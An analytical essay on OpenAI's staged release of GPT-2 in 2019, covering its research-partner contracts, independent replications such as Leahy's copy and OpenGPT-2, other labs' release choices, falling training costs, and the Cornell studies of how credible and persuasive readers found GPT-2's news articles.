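A partner had to give OpenAI 30 days to review a paper before publishing it. Universities often accept a review of this length in company-sponsored research, usually so that the company can protect patents or confidential information. Unless OpenAI answered early, a partner who wanted to publish a result before the full release on 5 November had to submit it to OpenAI by 6 October, and OpenAI did not announce the release date in advance. As a result, outsiders who wanted to argue about the final decision could easily have seen the evidence a month or two after OpenAI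 did.

OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds. This protected the partners, because OpenAI could not block a paper for being embarrassing or for helping a competitor. But OpenAI also decided what was unsafe. The clause was most likely to matter for a paper showing in detail how to misuse GPT-2, which would also make releasing the model look unwise. If OpenAI blocked such a paper, it would be hard for anyone, including OpenAI, to tell whether the reason was safety or embarrassment.

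The contract also put more of the liability on the partner than on OpenAI. A small institute or an independent researcher, without the lawyers and insurance of a large university, may decide not to sign on those terms. The contract therefore added to the advantage that established institutions already had.

There is some evidence that the partners remained free to publish unwelcome results. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell partners, published theirs in Foreign Affairs in August, and the Middlebury group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Both results were inconvenient for a lab planning a full release. If OpenAI had refused a paper, though, the public would probably not have heard of it. I think OpenAI's choice of partners limited independence more than the review clause did, because a critic it did not accept could not test the full model.

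The partnerships influenced the final release unevenly. In its November post, OpenAI reported findings from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Oregon or Texas. Oregon and Texas were studying bias and detection, and OpenAI described its in-house work on those topics instead.

### November: finishing the plan after others had overtaken it

OpenAI released the full model on Tuesday, 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported. It published a detector for GPT-2's output with the weights, and admitted that the detector would also help people who wanted to avoid detection. It had also written a model card, a short description of the model's proper uses and known problems. On its code page, OpenAI warned that nobody understood GPT-2's worst-case behaviour well and told users to evaluate the model carefully for their own purposes.

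The main evidence OpenAI cited for releasing the full model was Cornell's survey of how credible readers found GPT-2's text. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI said the small increase between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. In August, evidence that people believed GPT-2's text had made it more cautious.

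The two statements are consistent, because in August OpenAI was describing how convincing the text was, and in November how much more convincing the next model would make it. But in a staged release, comparing each model only with the one before can hide the total increase. The full model scored 0.84 points above the May model, but about three-quarters of that increase had already come with the August release, so the remainder looked small. A laboratory that reasons this way can release a very capable system through a series of small steps without ever asking whether it would have approved the whole increase at once. For GPT-2 the total increase was small, so this probably did little harm, but I think it would be a serious flaw with a longer series of models.

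OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and that determined people could build a model without its help.

By then, others had released models as large or larger. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, released his own version of GPT-2 in August, and the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, in September. OpenAI acknowledged this but completed its staged release as a "test case" that it hoped would help developers of more powerful models.

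Jack Clark had told MIT Technology Review in August that if AI researchers ever built a system with human-level general abilities, they would need many historical examples of how to handle dangerous research. AI had none, he said, so OpenAI was creating one. Cameron made the same argument about practising before it mattered.

It is a fair reason for writing up the process, negotiating contracts and keeping records, but a much weaker one for continuing to withhold the weights from late August onwards. In computer security, from which OpenAI had borrowed the idea, a researcher has little reason to keep a flaw secret once somebody else has published it. OpenAI withheld the weights for another eleven weeks after its August release. This let it and its partners finish more of their studies, but researchers who wanted the original model and not a copy had to wait. OpenAI also never had to do the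 hardest part of a staged release, which is to stop and tell the public that a larger model will not be coming because of something learned from a smaller one.

Reactions to the staged release were already divided in August 2019. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to reproduce but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment", though OpenAI was a member of his organisation.

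### How far other laboratories followed

The closest imitation was the release of Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence announced it in May and released the smaller versions to everyone. They gave the largest version, which was about the size of the full GPT-2, only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received it. OpenAI had four partners and negotiated a contract with each.

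Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who led the work, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He gave three reasons for sharing such models:

- They were not yet very dangerous. Propaganda has to stay on message, and people would still have to do a lot of work to direct the model. A full article also gives readers and detectors many chances to notice mistakes.
- They were easy to reproduce. The largest Grover cost $35,000 to train, about a third of what Howard had estimated for GPT-2, and a serious adversary could afford something bigger.
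- Researchers needed the weights. Computer-security experts study the strongest attack they can find, and Grover was also the basis of its own detector.

Zellers's argument was stronger for news articles than for other kinds of text. He noted that the programs of the time had trouble telling human from machine text only when the passage was at most two sentences long, which is about the length of the fake public comments that had worried Zelikman.

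His reasons also seem to support giving the largest Grover to everybody, which his team did not do. He considered letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights, but rejected this because it would either fail to stop abuse or get in the way of research on defences. He was also unhappy with his own system, because checking every applicant took a long time and his team had set the rules alone. Another group with a larger model might choose quite different rules. He suggested that researchers could examine the code and a smaller model first, and that reviewers could then vote on releasing the rest, though he admitted the idea had problems.

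Two companies also limited what they released. In May, Hugging Face, which makes software for language models, published a conversational program based on GPT-2. It discussed the ethics of releasing the program and decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, explaining that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2".

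This is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI's decision changed what others did. Zellers said the staged release had partly inspired his team's approach, and AI21 justified its choice by pointing to the sizes others had published. Without OpenAI's example, some of these groups would probably have released their largest models straight away. But the main thing they took from OpenAI was a size limit. AI21 gave no independent reason in that comparison for thinking 345 million parameters was safe, and OpenAI itself released a larger model the same month.

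Salesforce published the full weights of CTRL in September after asking the Partnership on AI for advice. It thus adopted the practice of reviewing a model before release, but not of withholding it. Review may be the more useful practice, since it can end in a decision to publish. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute, approved of a gradual release process but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted", even though his own institute had followed OpenAI.

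To involve other institutions, OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI in June on a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing and on ways to decide whether to publish. By November this had become a project called Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning. The project still had no agreed rules when OpenAI released the full model, so the field had no standard for judging the staged release.

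Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee in June, at a hearing mostly about faked video, and also brought up machine-written text. The publicity over GPT-2 may have helped him draw attention to the subject. I doubt that withholding the weights made much difference, since he could have described the same risks after a full release, perhaps with more examples.

### What OpenAI recommended

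Solaiman and colleagues ended their report with three recommendations. The first was to develop better ways of weighing the harms and benefits of publishing, with people from outside AI taking part. OpenAI had found this difficult because its May list of factors had no common measure for comparing a student's lost project with a possible rise in spam.

They also wanted standard arrangements for letting outsiders study a model's risks before its release. OpenAI's agreement was a start, but OpenAI negotiated only four partnerships in half a year. Grover's simpler application process reached far more people, but with less control over what they did.

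Finally, they called for better communication between laboratories. OpenAI's staff could rarely find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2. OpenAI said these conversations required candor about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to ask or what could be discussed. Laboratories also compete with each other, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about unpublished work.

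This was a serious gap because since May OpenAI had given the likelihood of copies as a reason for its decisions, and it mostly learned about other groups' progress when they published. In its August post, OpenAI said it knew of no public full-size copy. Nine days later, MIT Technology Review quoted Cohen about the one he had made.

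## June to September 2019: independent copies and larger models

Cohen's copy was the first full-size one that anyone could download, but Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had promised one earlier. On 6 June, 112 days after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

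### Connor Leahy's plan to publish

Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting the training text and testing his code.

Leahy got computing power, the expensive part, free from Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends researchers its TPUs, chips designed for machine learning. Whenever he ran out, he told the programme's staff, and they usually gave him more without asking for a formal application. He ended up with a pod, a large group of linked TPUs, which he believed was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He trained the model on it for about a week.

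He published his code, instructions for building the training text, and two smaller models. One of these was slightly larger than OpenAI's medium version, which made it the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public. He withheld only the weights of the full-size copy while he waited for objections.

Leahy's 11,000-word essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, gave his reasons for publishing the model. One was that models like this might push people to deal better with online misinformation. OpenAI contacted him almost immediately, and Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu talked with him for about an hour. Clark told him about the possible dangers and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy learned that OpenAI had debated its decision more thoroughly than its blog post suggested, but he still meant to publish.

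Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded Leahy to drop his plan. Leahy explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) on 13 June, a week after announcing the plan. He still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now argued that somebody would eventually build a more dangerous system, and that "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms before that happens". Careers and market share depend on being first, so researchers who stop to check for dangers risk losing out to those who don't. He thought researchers would stop only if their colleagues respected the delay, and that colleagues should do so even when the worry turned out to be wrong.

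This is close to Cameron's case for changing publication habits early. Leahy's version is weak in its last step, because if outsiders must respect every safety concern, including mistaken ones, a laboratory can stop others from publishing a copy just by stating a concern. Leahy wanted to allow extra evaluation, which would have been easier to defend with a time limit or a duty to publish the evidence. OpenAI had offered neither by June.

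His approach had one clear advantage over simply uploading the file. By announcing his plan and waiting for replies, he gave more cautious people a chance to argue before it was too late. This matters because when several groups can each publish something, the least cautious of them decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose six groups each have a one-in-five chance of publishing a copy within half a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. To raise it to 90%, each group's chance of publishing would have to fall below 2%.

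One reader on the forum LessWrong thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris, who changed Leahy's mind, confirmed that he wouldn't have got in touch if Leahy had not gone public. Another reader called the decision purely symbolic and suspected that Leahy had chosen the course that made him look best because he knew by then that his copy did not work well.

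### How good Leahy's copy was

Leahy disclosed the problem himself in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) on the day he announced his decision. He had made beginner's mistakes in testing, such as letting training text into the test data. The samples he had shown came from a model about halfway through training. He had assumed that similar hardware and a close reading of the paper would produce a similar model. OpenAI then helped him measure the model properly.

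The measure was perplexity, the score of a model's uncertainty that researchers had argued over in February. A lower score is better. Researchers calculate it by dividing one by the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, multiplying the results together, and taking the *n*th root for *n* words. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4.

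| Test text | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The first two columns of scores come from Leahy's addendum, and the earlier records come from OpenAI's *Better language models*. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically gave the right word a probability of about 12%, while Leahy's copy gave it less than 1%. His copy also did worse than the earlier record on all three tests, though some of the record-holding models had trained on similar text. Leahy doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

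OpenAI had not published its training code, so Leahy had to guess several settings, including how fast the model should learn at each stage. He also had to replace the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, because the one he believed OpenAI had used needed more memory than his TPUs had. He built his own collection of text and guessed how OpenAI had joined the documents. He later thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he decided not to try.

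Leahy still saw a small risk in publishing, since someone could start from his weights and save part of the cost of training a better model. But the release he gave up would have given people very little new ability. The episode is therefore more useful as evidence about OpenAI's influence on norms than about access to the model. It is good evidence of influence on one person, since Leahy had finished the training, disagreed with OpenAI and named the conversations that changed his mind.

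His failure is also evidence that withholding the training code worked for a while. He had the published paper and plenty of computing power and spent months on the project, but his model was still poor.

### OpenGPT-2

Two months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had working code and settings to start from. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, explains that they took the code of Grover, the fake-news model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, and changed it to train on GPT-2's task of predicting the next word. They kept most of Grover's settings, which had already worked for the Grover team on a similarly large collection of text, and so avoided the guesswork that had probably spoiled Leahy's copy. They also used the program for splitting text into tokens that OpenAI had published with its small models.

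The training text took more work, because OpenAI had described its own collection only briefly. They rebuilt it in steps:

1. They extracted the links from a large archive of Reddit posts, keeping those with more than three upvotes.
2. They removed links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.
3. They removed Wikipedia, because many standard tests use its articles and a model that had trained on them would score too well.
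4. They pulled the text out of each page and kept only what a language-recognition program identified as English.
5. They compared documents by the short sequences of five words or tokens that they contained, and removed near-duplicates, meaning those with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. They dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens, because short pages tended to be incoherent.

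The resulting collection was similar to OpenAI's but not identical. When OpenAI released part of its text, the researchers who built the copy found documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. They had set no upper limit on the length of documents in their own collection.

They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, where Leahy's copy had done much worse. They published no test of whether readers believed the copy's output. Like GPT-2, the copy could contradict its prompt. One sample begins with an instruction to argue that recycling is bad for the world. After a few sentences of complaint, the text starts recommending recycling, and it ends as an advertisement for a recycling network.

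Gokaslan and Cohen estimated that training the model on rented computers would cost about $50,000. Like Leahy, they got their computing from Google's research programme, and they noted that Google's help did not mean it agreed with their views. They published the weights and a web notebook in which people could generate text without setting up the model.

The Brown group had tried several times to contact Radford and his co-authors about the details of the model and its evaluation, without success. OpenAI had sought out Leahy within days and helped him test his copy. A longer conversation might not have changed the Brown group's plans, but the contrast shows how much OpenAI's attempt to coordinate with other researchers depended on chance contacts.

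### OpenWebText

Gokaslan and Cohen also published the rebuilt training text. In *OpenWebText Corpus* (Gokaslan and Cohen, 2019), they waived all rights to the packaging of the data, noted that they did not own the text, and invited others to use the corpus to reproduce GPT-2 and for other projects. Facebook trained its language model RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText that summer.

This was a lasting benefit to open research. It came from OpenAI's secrecy, but probably not from the nine-month delay. OpenAI never released its full training text, even in November, so researchers would still have had a reason to rebuild it if the weights had come out in February.

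### Could spammers have made a copy?

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. First, they wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate without specialised knowledge. Two master's students with no experience of language models had replicated it, so an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same. Second, they argued, as Howard had, that defenders needed such models.

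They were new to language models but not to programming, and two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were their co-authors. They also had Grover's code, which Leahy had lacked when his attempt failed. Google gave them the computing, which a spammer would have had to pay for or obtain by posing as a researcher. Google seems to have asked applicants few questions, so a spammer could have deceived it, but only by sounding like someone who trains large models.

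The price matters because a spammer would compare the full model with the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, which had been free since May. Suppose one in four of the smaller model's samples is usable as a fake comment, and one in three of the full model's. If a worker spends ten seconds judging each sample, the full model saves ten seconds per comment, which is worth less than two cents at $6 an hour. The spammer would have to post three million comments to recover $50,000, or six million if the first attempt failed, as Leahy's did.

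Gokaslan and Cohen pointed out that slower training is much cheaper. But Howard's $20,000 option took ten months, so someone who started on the day of the announcement would have finished in December, a month after OpenAI released the original.

The strongest argument for the students' claim is that a skilled programmer could have spread the cost by building one model and selling access to many spammers. Solaiman and colleagues saw no sign of such a programmer on the public forums they monitored. The people they found discussing misuse understood little about machine learning. They attributed the discussion to February's press coverage, and most of it had died down by mid-May.

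AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, correctly concludes that a bad actor "with sufficient technical skill and compute resources" could have made a copy, but few spammers had both. The Brown copy showed that replication was easier than many people had assumed, especially for companies, governments and well-equipped students. It remained too difficult for an ordinary spammer, who could not easily get the model until Gokaslan and Cohen posted the weights and downloading a file was enough. Publishing the weights made their claim that anyone could have the model much more accurate.

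They could answer that someone else would have published soon. OpenAI's own evidence partly supports this. By August it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so many laboratories could apparently make a copy. But none of the groups had released one, so spammers had gained nothing from them. OpenAI also did not name the groups or say how it judged their copies, and Leahy's case shows that a researcher can sincerely but wrongly claim a replication.

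The groups, more than five in all, may have held back their models out of caution, for commercial reasons, or because a copy of someone else's model wasn't worth publishing. Only caution would count as OpenAI's influence. By summer, the public lacked access less because such a model was hard to build than because a handful of groups had each chosen to keep theirs private.

### Larger models from Nvidia and Salesforce

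Two companies also trained models larger than GPT-2 during these months. In August, Nvidia announced that it had trained a model of GPT-2's design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. It used Megatron-LM, its system for splitting a model too large for one graphics processor across many. Nvidia published the code but did not release the model's weights. Few people had the hundreds of processors needed to use the code at that scale, so the public learned from the announcement that such a model could be trained, but it did little to give people access to one.

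Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, along with its weights around 11 September. CTRL is easier to steer than GPT-2 because each text in its training data carried a label for its source or type, such as a product review, and a user who starts with the same label gets text of that kind. GPT-2 users had to hint at the desired style through the opening words or fine-tune the model. CTRL may therefore have been more convenient for producing fake reviews, and OpenAI could not prevent that use by continuing to withhold GPT-2.

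### The lead time

Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. Even if that date is slightly wrong, the gap was between 187 and 196 days, because their post mentions the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI released on 20 August, and MIT Technology Review quoted Cohen about the copy on 29 August. Counting from 22 August, the copy was available for the last 75 of the 264 days during which OpenAI withheld the full model.

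Howard and Zelikman were roughly right in February when they predicted that a copy would take months. It took a little over six. The New York University professor who expected one sooner was too optimistic, at least about anyone who published their work. If Leahy's copy had been good and he had released it as planned, OpenAI's lead would have been 137 days.

The answer changes with what counts as a comparable model:

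| Standard | First model to meet it | Lead time | Rest of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as credible to readers | OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2, 20 August | 187 days | 77 days |
| Same size and design, similar perplexity | OpenGPT-2, 22 August | 189 days | 75 days |
| At least the same size, from a company's research team | CTRL, about 11 September | about 209 days | about 55 days |
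| Equal to GPT-2 in a direct test on readers | None before the original, 5 November | 264 days | none |

Requiring proof that another model equalled GPT-2 is too strict for judging misuse, because a propagandist only needs text that is good enough for the purpose. By that standard, the delay worked to the end, since nobody had shown that readers found OpenGPT-2 or CTRL as convincing as the original. The standard does suit a researcher who wants to study GPT-2 itself, with its particular biases and errors.

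OpenAI's own August release mattered at least as much for misuse as the copy did. Cornell researchers had found in a survey that the 774-million-parameter model was almost as credible as the full one, and the gap was too small to matter much to a spammer. Anyone could download the smaller model, with OpenAI's documentation, two days before the Brown copy appeared. Even if Gokaslan and Cohen had published nothing, OpenAI would have withheld only a slight improvement during the last eleven weeks of the delay.

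For about 27 weeks, the delay therefore kept a model of roughly this quality from people who could not build one. For the first 11 of those weeks, the best GPT-2 they could get was the 124-million-parameter version. For most of the other 16, it was a model of about 355 million parameters, so the delay withheld less of an advantage from them.

### What a copy costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, has tried several times to see how cheaply he can train GPT-2. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026), he estimates that the original training cost $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The figure is approximate because he took the inputs from a Reddit thread and a model card, but it is close to the Brown group's $50,000 and to Howard's estimate without its allowance for trial and error.

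Karpathy's later results cover two versions of GPT-2. In some of these results, a model with a newer design matches the original's test scores.

| Date | Version of GPT-2 | What the new model matched | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 124 million | Size and design | 90 minutes | $20 |
| July 2024 | 1.5 billion | Size and design | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 1.5 billion | Overall performance | about 12 hours | about $290 |
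| January 2026 | 1.5 billion | Test scores | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 1.5 billion | Test scores | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The figures for the small version come from Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). Two months later, Tom's Hardware reported the full-size run in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The run used one server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, at $28 an hour. According to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), Karpathy cautioned that he had not fully tuned the code or tested the model comprehensively.

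The cheaper results come from nanochat, a small program that Karpathy wrote for training a chatbot from scratch. Willison's *nanochat* reported that in October 2025, about twelve hours of training on a $24-an-hour server produced a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2. The target for the 2026 runs was GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests. The *nanochat* project page lists a 4 March run that passed it in 2.02 hours, after a contributor switched to better training text. RepoPilot, an automated summary of code projects, lists 1.65 hours for 14 March, or about $40 at the same rate. These models match GPT-2 on the tests but are not copies of it, so $672 remains the better figure for a model of the original size and design.

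The small version has become very cheap to train. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined a public contest to train a model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100s, starting from the 124-million-parameter design. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $24 an hour, the fastest run costs about 57 cents. Four of the 77 records list an AI agent alongside a person, though METR considered those improvements fairly shallow.

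Karpathy attributes the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching the full model to better hardware, software, training methods and data, and says the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other estimates differ because they measure different things. METR cites one analysis that finds a 707-fold gain in speed on unchanged hardware and another that finds a 75-fold fall in cost. In both, the amount of arithmetic needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 each year, or about 30 over seven years. The rest of the gain comes from doing the arithmetic faster and more cheaply.

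Gokaslan and Cohen ended GPT-2's lead time by using Grover's code and free computing from Google. Falling prices contributed little. At Karpathy's average rate, the cost of a copy halves about every nine months, the length of OpenAI's delay. In 2019 it would have fallen from $43,000 to about $22,000, still far too much for most spammers.

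## Experiments on persuasion and extremist propaganda during the delay

OpenAI's partners at Cornell and Middlebury spent part of the delay testing how useful GPT-2 would be to a propagandist. OpenAI relied on one of their studies when it released the full model.

### News stories chosen by hand

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, worked with Miles McCain, the founder of Politiwatch, which campaigns for privacy and open government. They had GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They then recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each reader rated the credibility of either the real article or one of GPT-2's versions.

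In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the real Times article. Solaiman and colleagues found that about 66% of readers believed the articles from the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% believed those from the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. One text from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the Times article. But about one reader in six did not find the real article credible, so some of the doubt about GPT-2's articles probably reflected distrust of newspapers in general.

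Kreps and McCain picked the texts themselves, generating 20 or 25 continuations at a time and keeping the best two to four. A propagandist who worked the same way would have to read at least five articles for each one used. According to the *Appendix* (2020) to the published study, they looked for good grammar, correct facts and a story that stayed on its subject. One rejected text began with North Korea and turned into a long passage about Easter cakes.

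The selection was less strict than this suggests. The *Appendix* gives two errors as examples of what the researchers screened out. In one, a congressman chairs a committee that does not exist. In the other, "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, is treated as the initials of Kim Jong-un's father. But both errors appear in the articles that the *Appendix* lists as shown to readers. If the list is right, about two-thirds of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible despite mistakes like these.

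GPT-2 was also helped by the real Times sentences that Kreps and McCain had given it. Every machine-written version opened with these sentences, up to about ninety words, which described the actual event in the newspaper's style. The test was realistic, since a propagandist could do the same, but the readers were judging a mixture of real and synthetic text.

Readers judged whether the article was credible, not whether a person or a machine had written it, and either can write true or false stories. The results are good evidence that GPT-2's articles could pass as news, but weaker evidence about whether someone looking for machine-written text could have spotted it.

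The *Appendix* gives two dates for Kreps and McCain's test of the 774-million-parameter model: 9 September in its text and 10 August in a table. The August date is more likely, because Solaiman and colleagues mention an earlier version of their report in which this model sometimes did better than the full one, and they published their first version on 20 August. If so, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model that day, it already had evidence that readers found the model's best articles about as credible as the full model's.

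### Automatic stories and the credibility score

Hand-picked articles show what propagandists could achieve if they took the time to select the output. In October, Kreps and McCain tested a less laborious method, in which nobody read the stories before the public did. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article about the ship. A short program then removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and any unfinished sentence at the end. About 200 people read stories from each model, and no two read the same story.

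Each reader rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total from 3–12 to 1–10, which amounts to subtracting two. A reader who found the story very believable (4), somewhat accurate (3) and not very clear (2) would give it a score of 7.

This survey produced the averages that OpenAI cited in November, which were 6.07 for the smallest of the three models, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.91 for the full model. On the original questions' scale, the full model's average answer was just under 3, or "somewhat". The increase from 6.72 to 6.91 is small, equivalent to about one reader in five raising one of the three answers by one point.

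A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Readers disagreed a lot, and the reliability figures in the *Appendix* imply that individual scores typically lay about 1.9 points from the average. With some 200 readers per model, the average scores of two equally good models would usually differ by about 0.19 by chance. The observed difference was exactly that size, so Kreps and McCain could not call it statistically significant. The earlier difference of 0.65 is more than three times as large.

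The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the models differed more in accuracy than in believability or clarity, but believability mattered more to readers. Many noticed mistakes and explained them away. One reader trusted a story from the 355-million-parameter model because it seemed "academic with sources". Others relied on what they already thought of President Trump or North Korea. One reader, however, objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

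All of these results come from one sentence about one event. Few Americans knew enough about the ship to check the details, and many would have believed almost anything about North Korea. Readers might have found a story about their own town or profession much less convincing. GPT-2 also wrote better on subjects that were common in its training text, so its results on a major foreign-policy story may not apply to obscure ones.

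### Was the last step small enough to justify release?

OpenAI treated the full model's small gain over the previous one as a reason to release it. The argument is sensible in principle, because withholding a model can only prevent harm that people couldn't already do with available models. But it depends on how precisely the study measured the gain.

The study didn't measure the difference precisely enough to rule out a large effect, but OpenAI treated the average as a measurement of a small one. By the same calculation as above, the results are compatible with anything from the full model being 0.2 points worse to its being almost 0.6 points better. The upper figure is nearly as large as the step from the 355-million to the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI called significant. Kreps and McCain would have needed about 1,600 readers per model, eight times as many as they had, for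 a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19. They expected the difference to become statistically significant with more readers.

The people who read the full model's stories were also slightly better educated than the other readers. About 64% of them had a college degree, compared with 58% of those who read the 355-million-parameter model's stories. This may have slightly lowered the full model's score, because in another of the Cornell surveys people with degrees were generally harder to convince.

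An average can also hide an improvement in the best stories, which matter more to a propagandist who throws away the failures. In the appendix they wrote for Solaiman and colleagues, Kreps and McCain reported that 19 of the 200 people who read the full model's stories gave a perfect 10 and another 19 gave a 9. For the 774-million-parameter model, 14 readers gave each of these scores. The full model's stories therefore scored 9 or above 19% of the time, compared with 14% for the smaller model's. At those rates, someone who wanted 100 such stories would have to generate about 530 with the full model and about 710 with the smaller one.

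These figures are no more reliable than the averages, because a gap of ten readers out of 200 can also arise by chance. A test of the whole range of scores in the *Appendix* found no detectable difference between the two models. Each story had only one reader, so a score of 10 may reflect a generous reader rather than an especially good story. Kreps and McCain would have had to show each story to several people to find out which model wrote the best ones.

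The earlier study is better evidence on this point because it compared texts that people had already chosen for quality. In that comparison, the two models did about equally well. I think OpenAI was probably right that the full model was only a little more convincing, at least for news articles, though the October survey provided little evidence for this.

The argument also depended on OpenAI's own August release. Without that release, the relevant comparison would have been with the 355-million-parameter model, and the gain over that model was much too large to be due to chance.

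### The published study and the test of persuasion

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) added an experiment on whether a story persuades readers, which is different from whether they believe it. The researchers ran it in September 2019, two months before the full release, but OpenAI's November post and report discussed only the credibility studies.

Each of the 1,506 readers read an article about migrants travelling through Mexico towards the United States. Some read an original from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News. Others read the full model's continuation of one of these articles, with or without a warning that it might contain false or AI-written material. They then answered questions about immigration and President Trump's proposed border wall.

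Two people ranked 20 outputs for each article, and the researchers used the best one. In September 2019, even the best output could stray far from its subject. The continuation of the Associated Press story ended with the presidents of Ukraine and the United States and a statement from a Greek politician. The one based on the Fox News story placed law-enforcement officers inside NASA.

Party loyalty affected whether people believed the articles. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to believe the news in general, and more likely to doubt GPT-2's version when it carried a warning. But the articles barely changed people's views on policy. Republicans strongly supported the wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever article they had read.

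| Cornell survey, 2019 | How the texts were chosen | Readers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, North Korean ship | Best few of 20 or 25 | 1,512 | About 66% believed the 355-million-parameter model and 75% the two larger ones |
| September, migrants | Best of 20 | 1,506 | Party affected belief, but policy views hardly moved |
| October, North Korean ship | Automatically | 609 | Average scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 |

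The policy result is evidence against the fear that one fake article could change what people want from their government. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a long campaign. The survey could also easily miss existing opinions becoming stronger, because a person who already strongly supports a wall can't give a stronger answer.

Kreps and McCain argued in a later Brookings commentary, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that this hardening was the greater danger. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread propaganda during the 2016 American election, had tried to deepen divisions rather than convert people. A propagandist could also use GPT-2 to produce so much noise that citizens stopped paying attention. Both are plausible aims, but the Cornell experiments tested neither. Kreps and McCain approved of the delay because it gave OpenAI time to monitor the model's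 use and add safeguards.

The preprint of *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), first posted that February, describes the first experiment as a test of "human detection" of AI-written text. The journal version, published that November, calls it a test of "human perceptions", which is closer to what the readers did. Both versions conclude that people are "largely incapable" of telling machine text from human text, a stronger claim than the questions support. The researchers did not add readers to the 2019 comparison of model sizes, so the difference between the two largest models remained unresolved.

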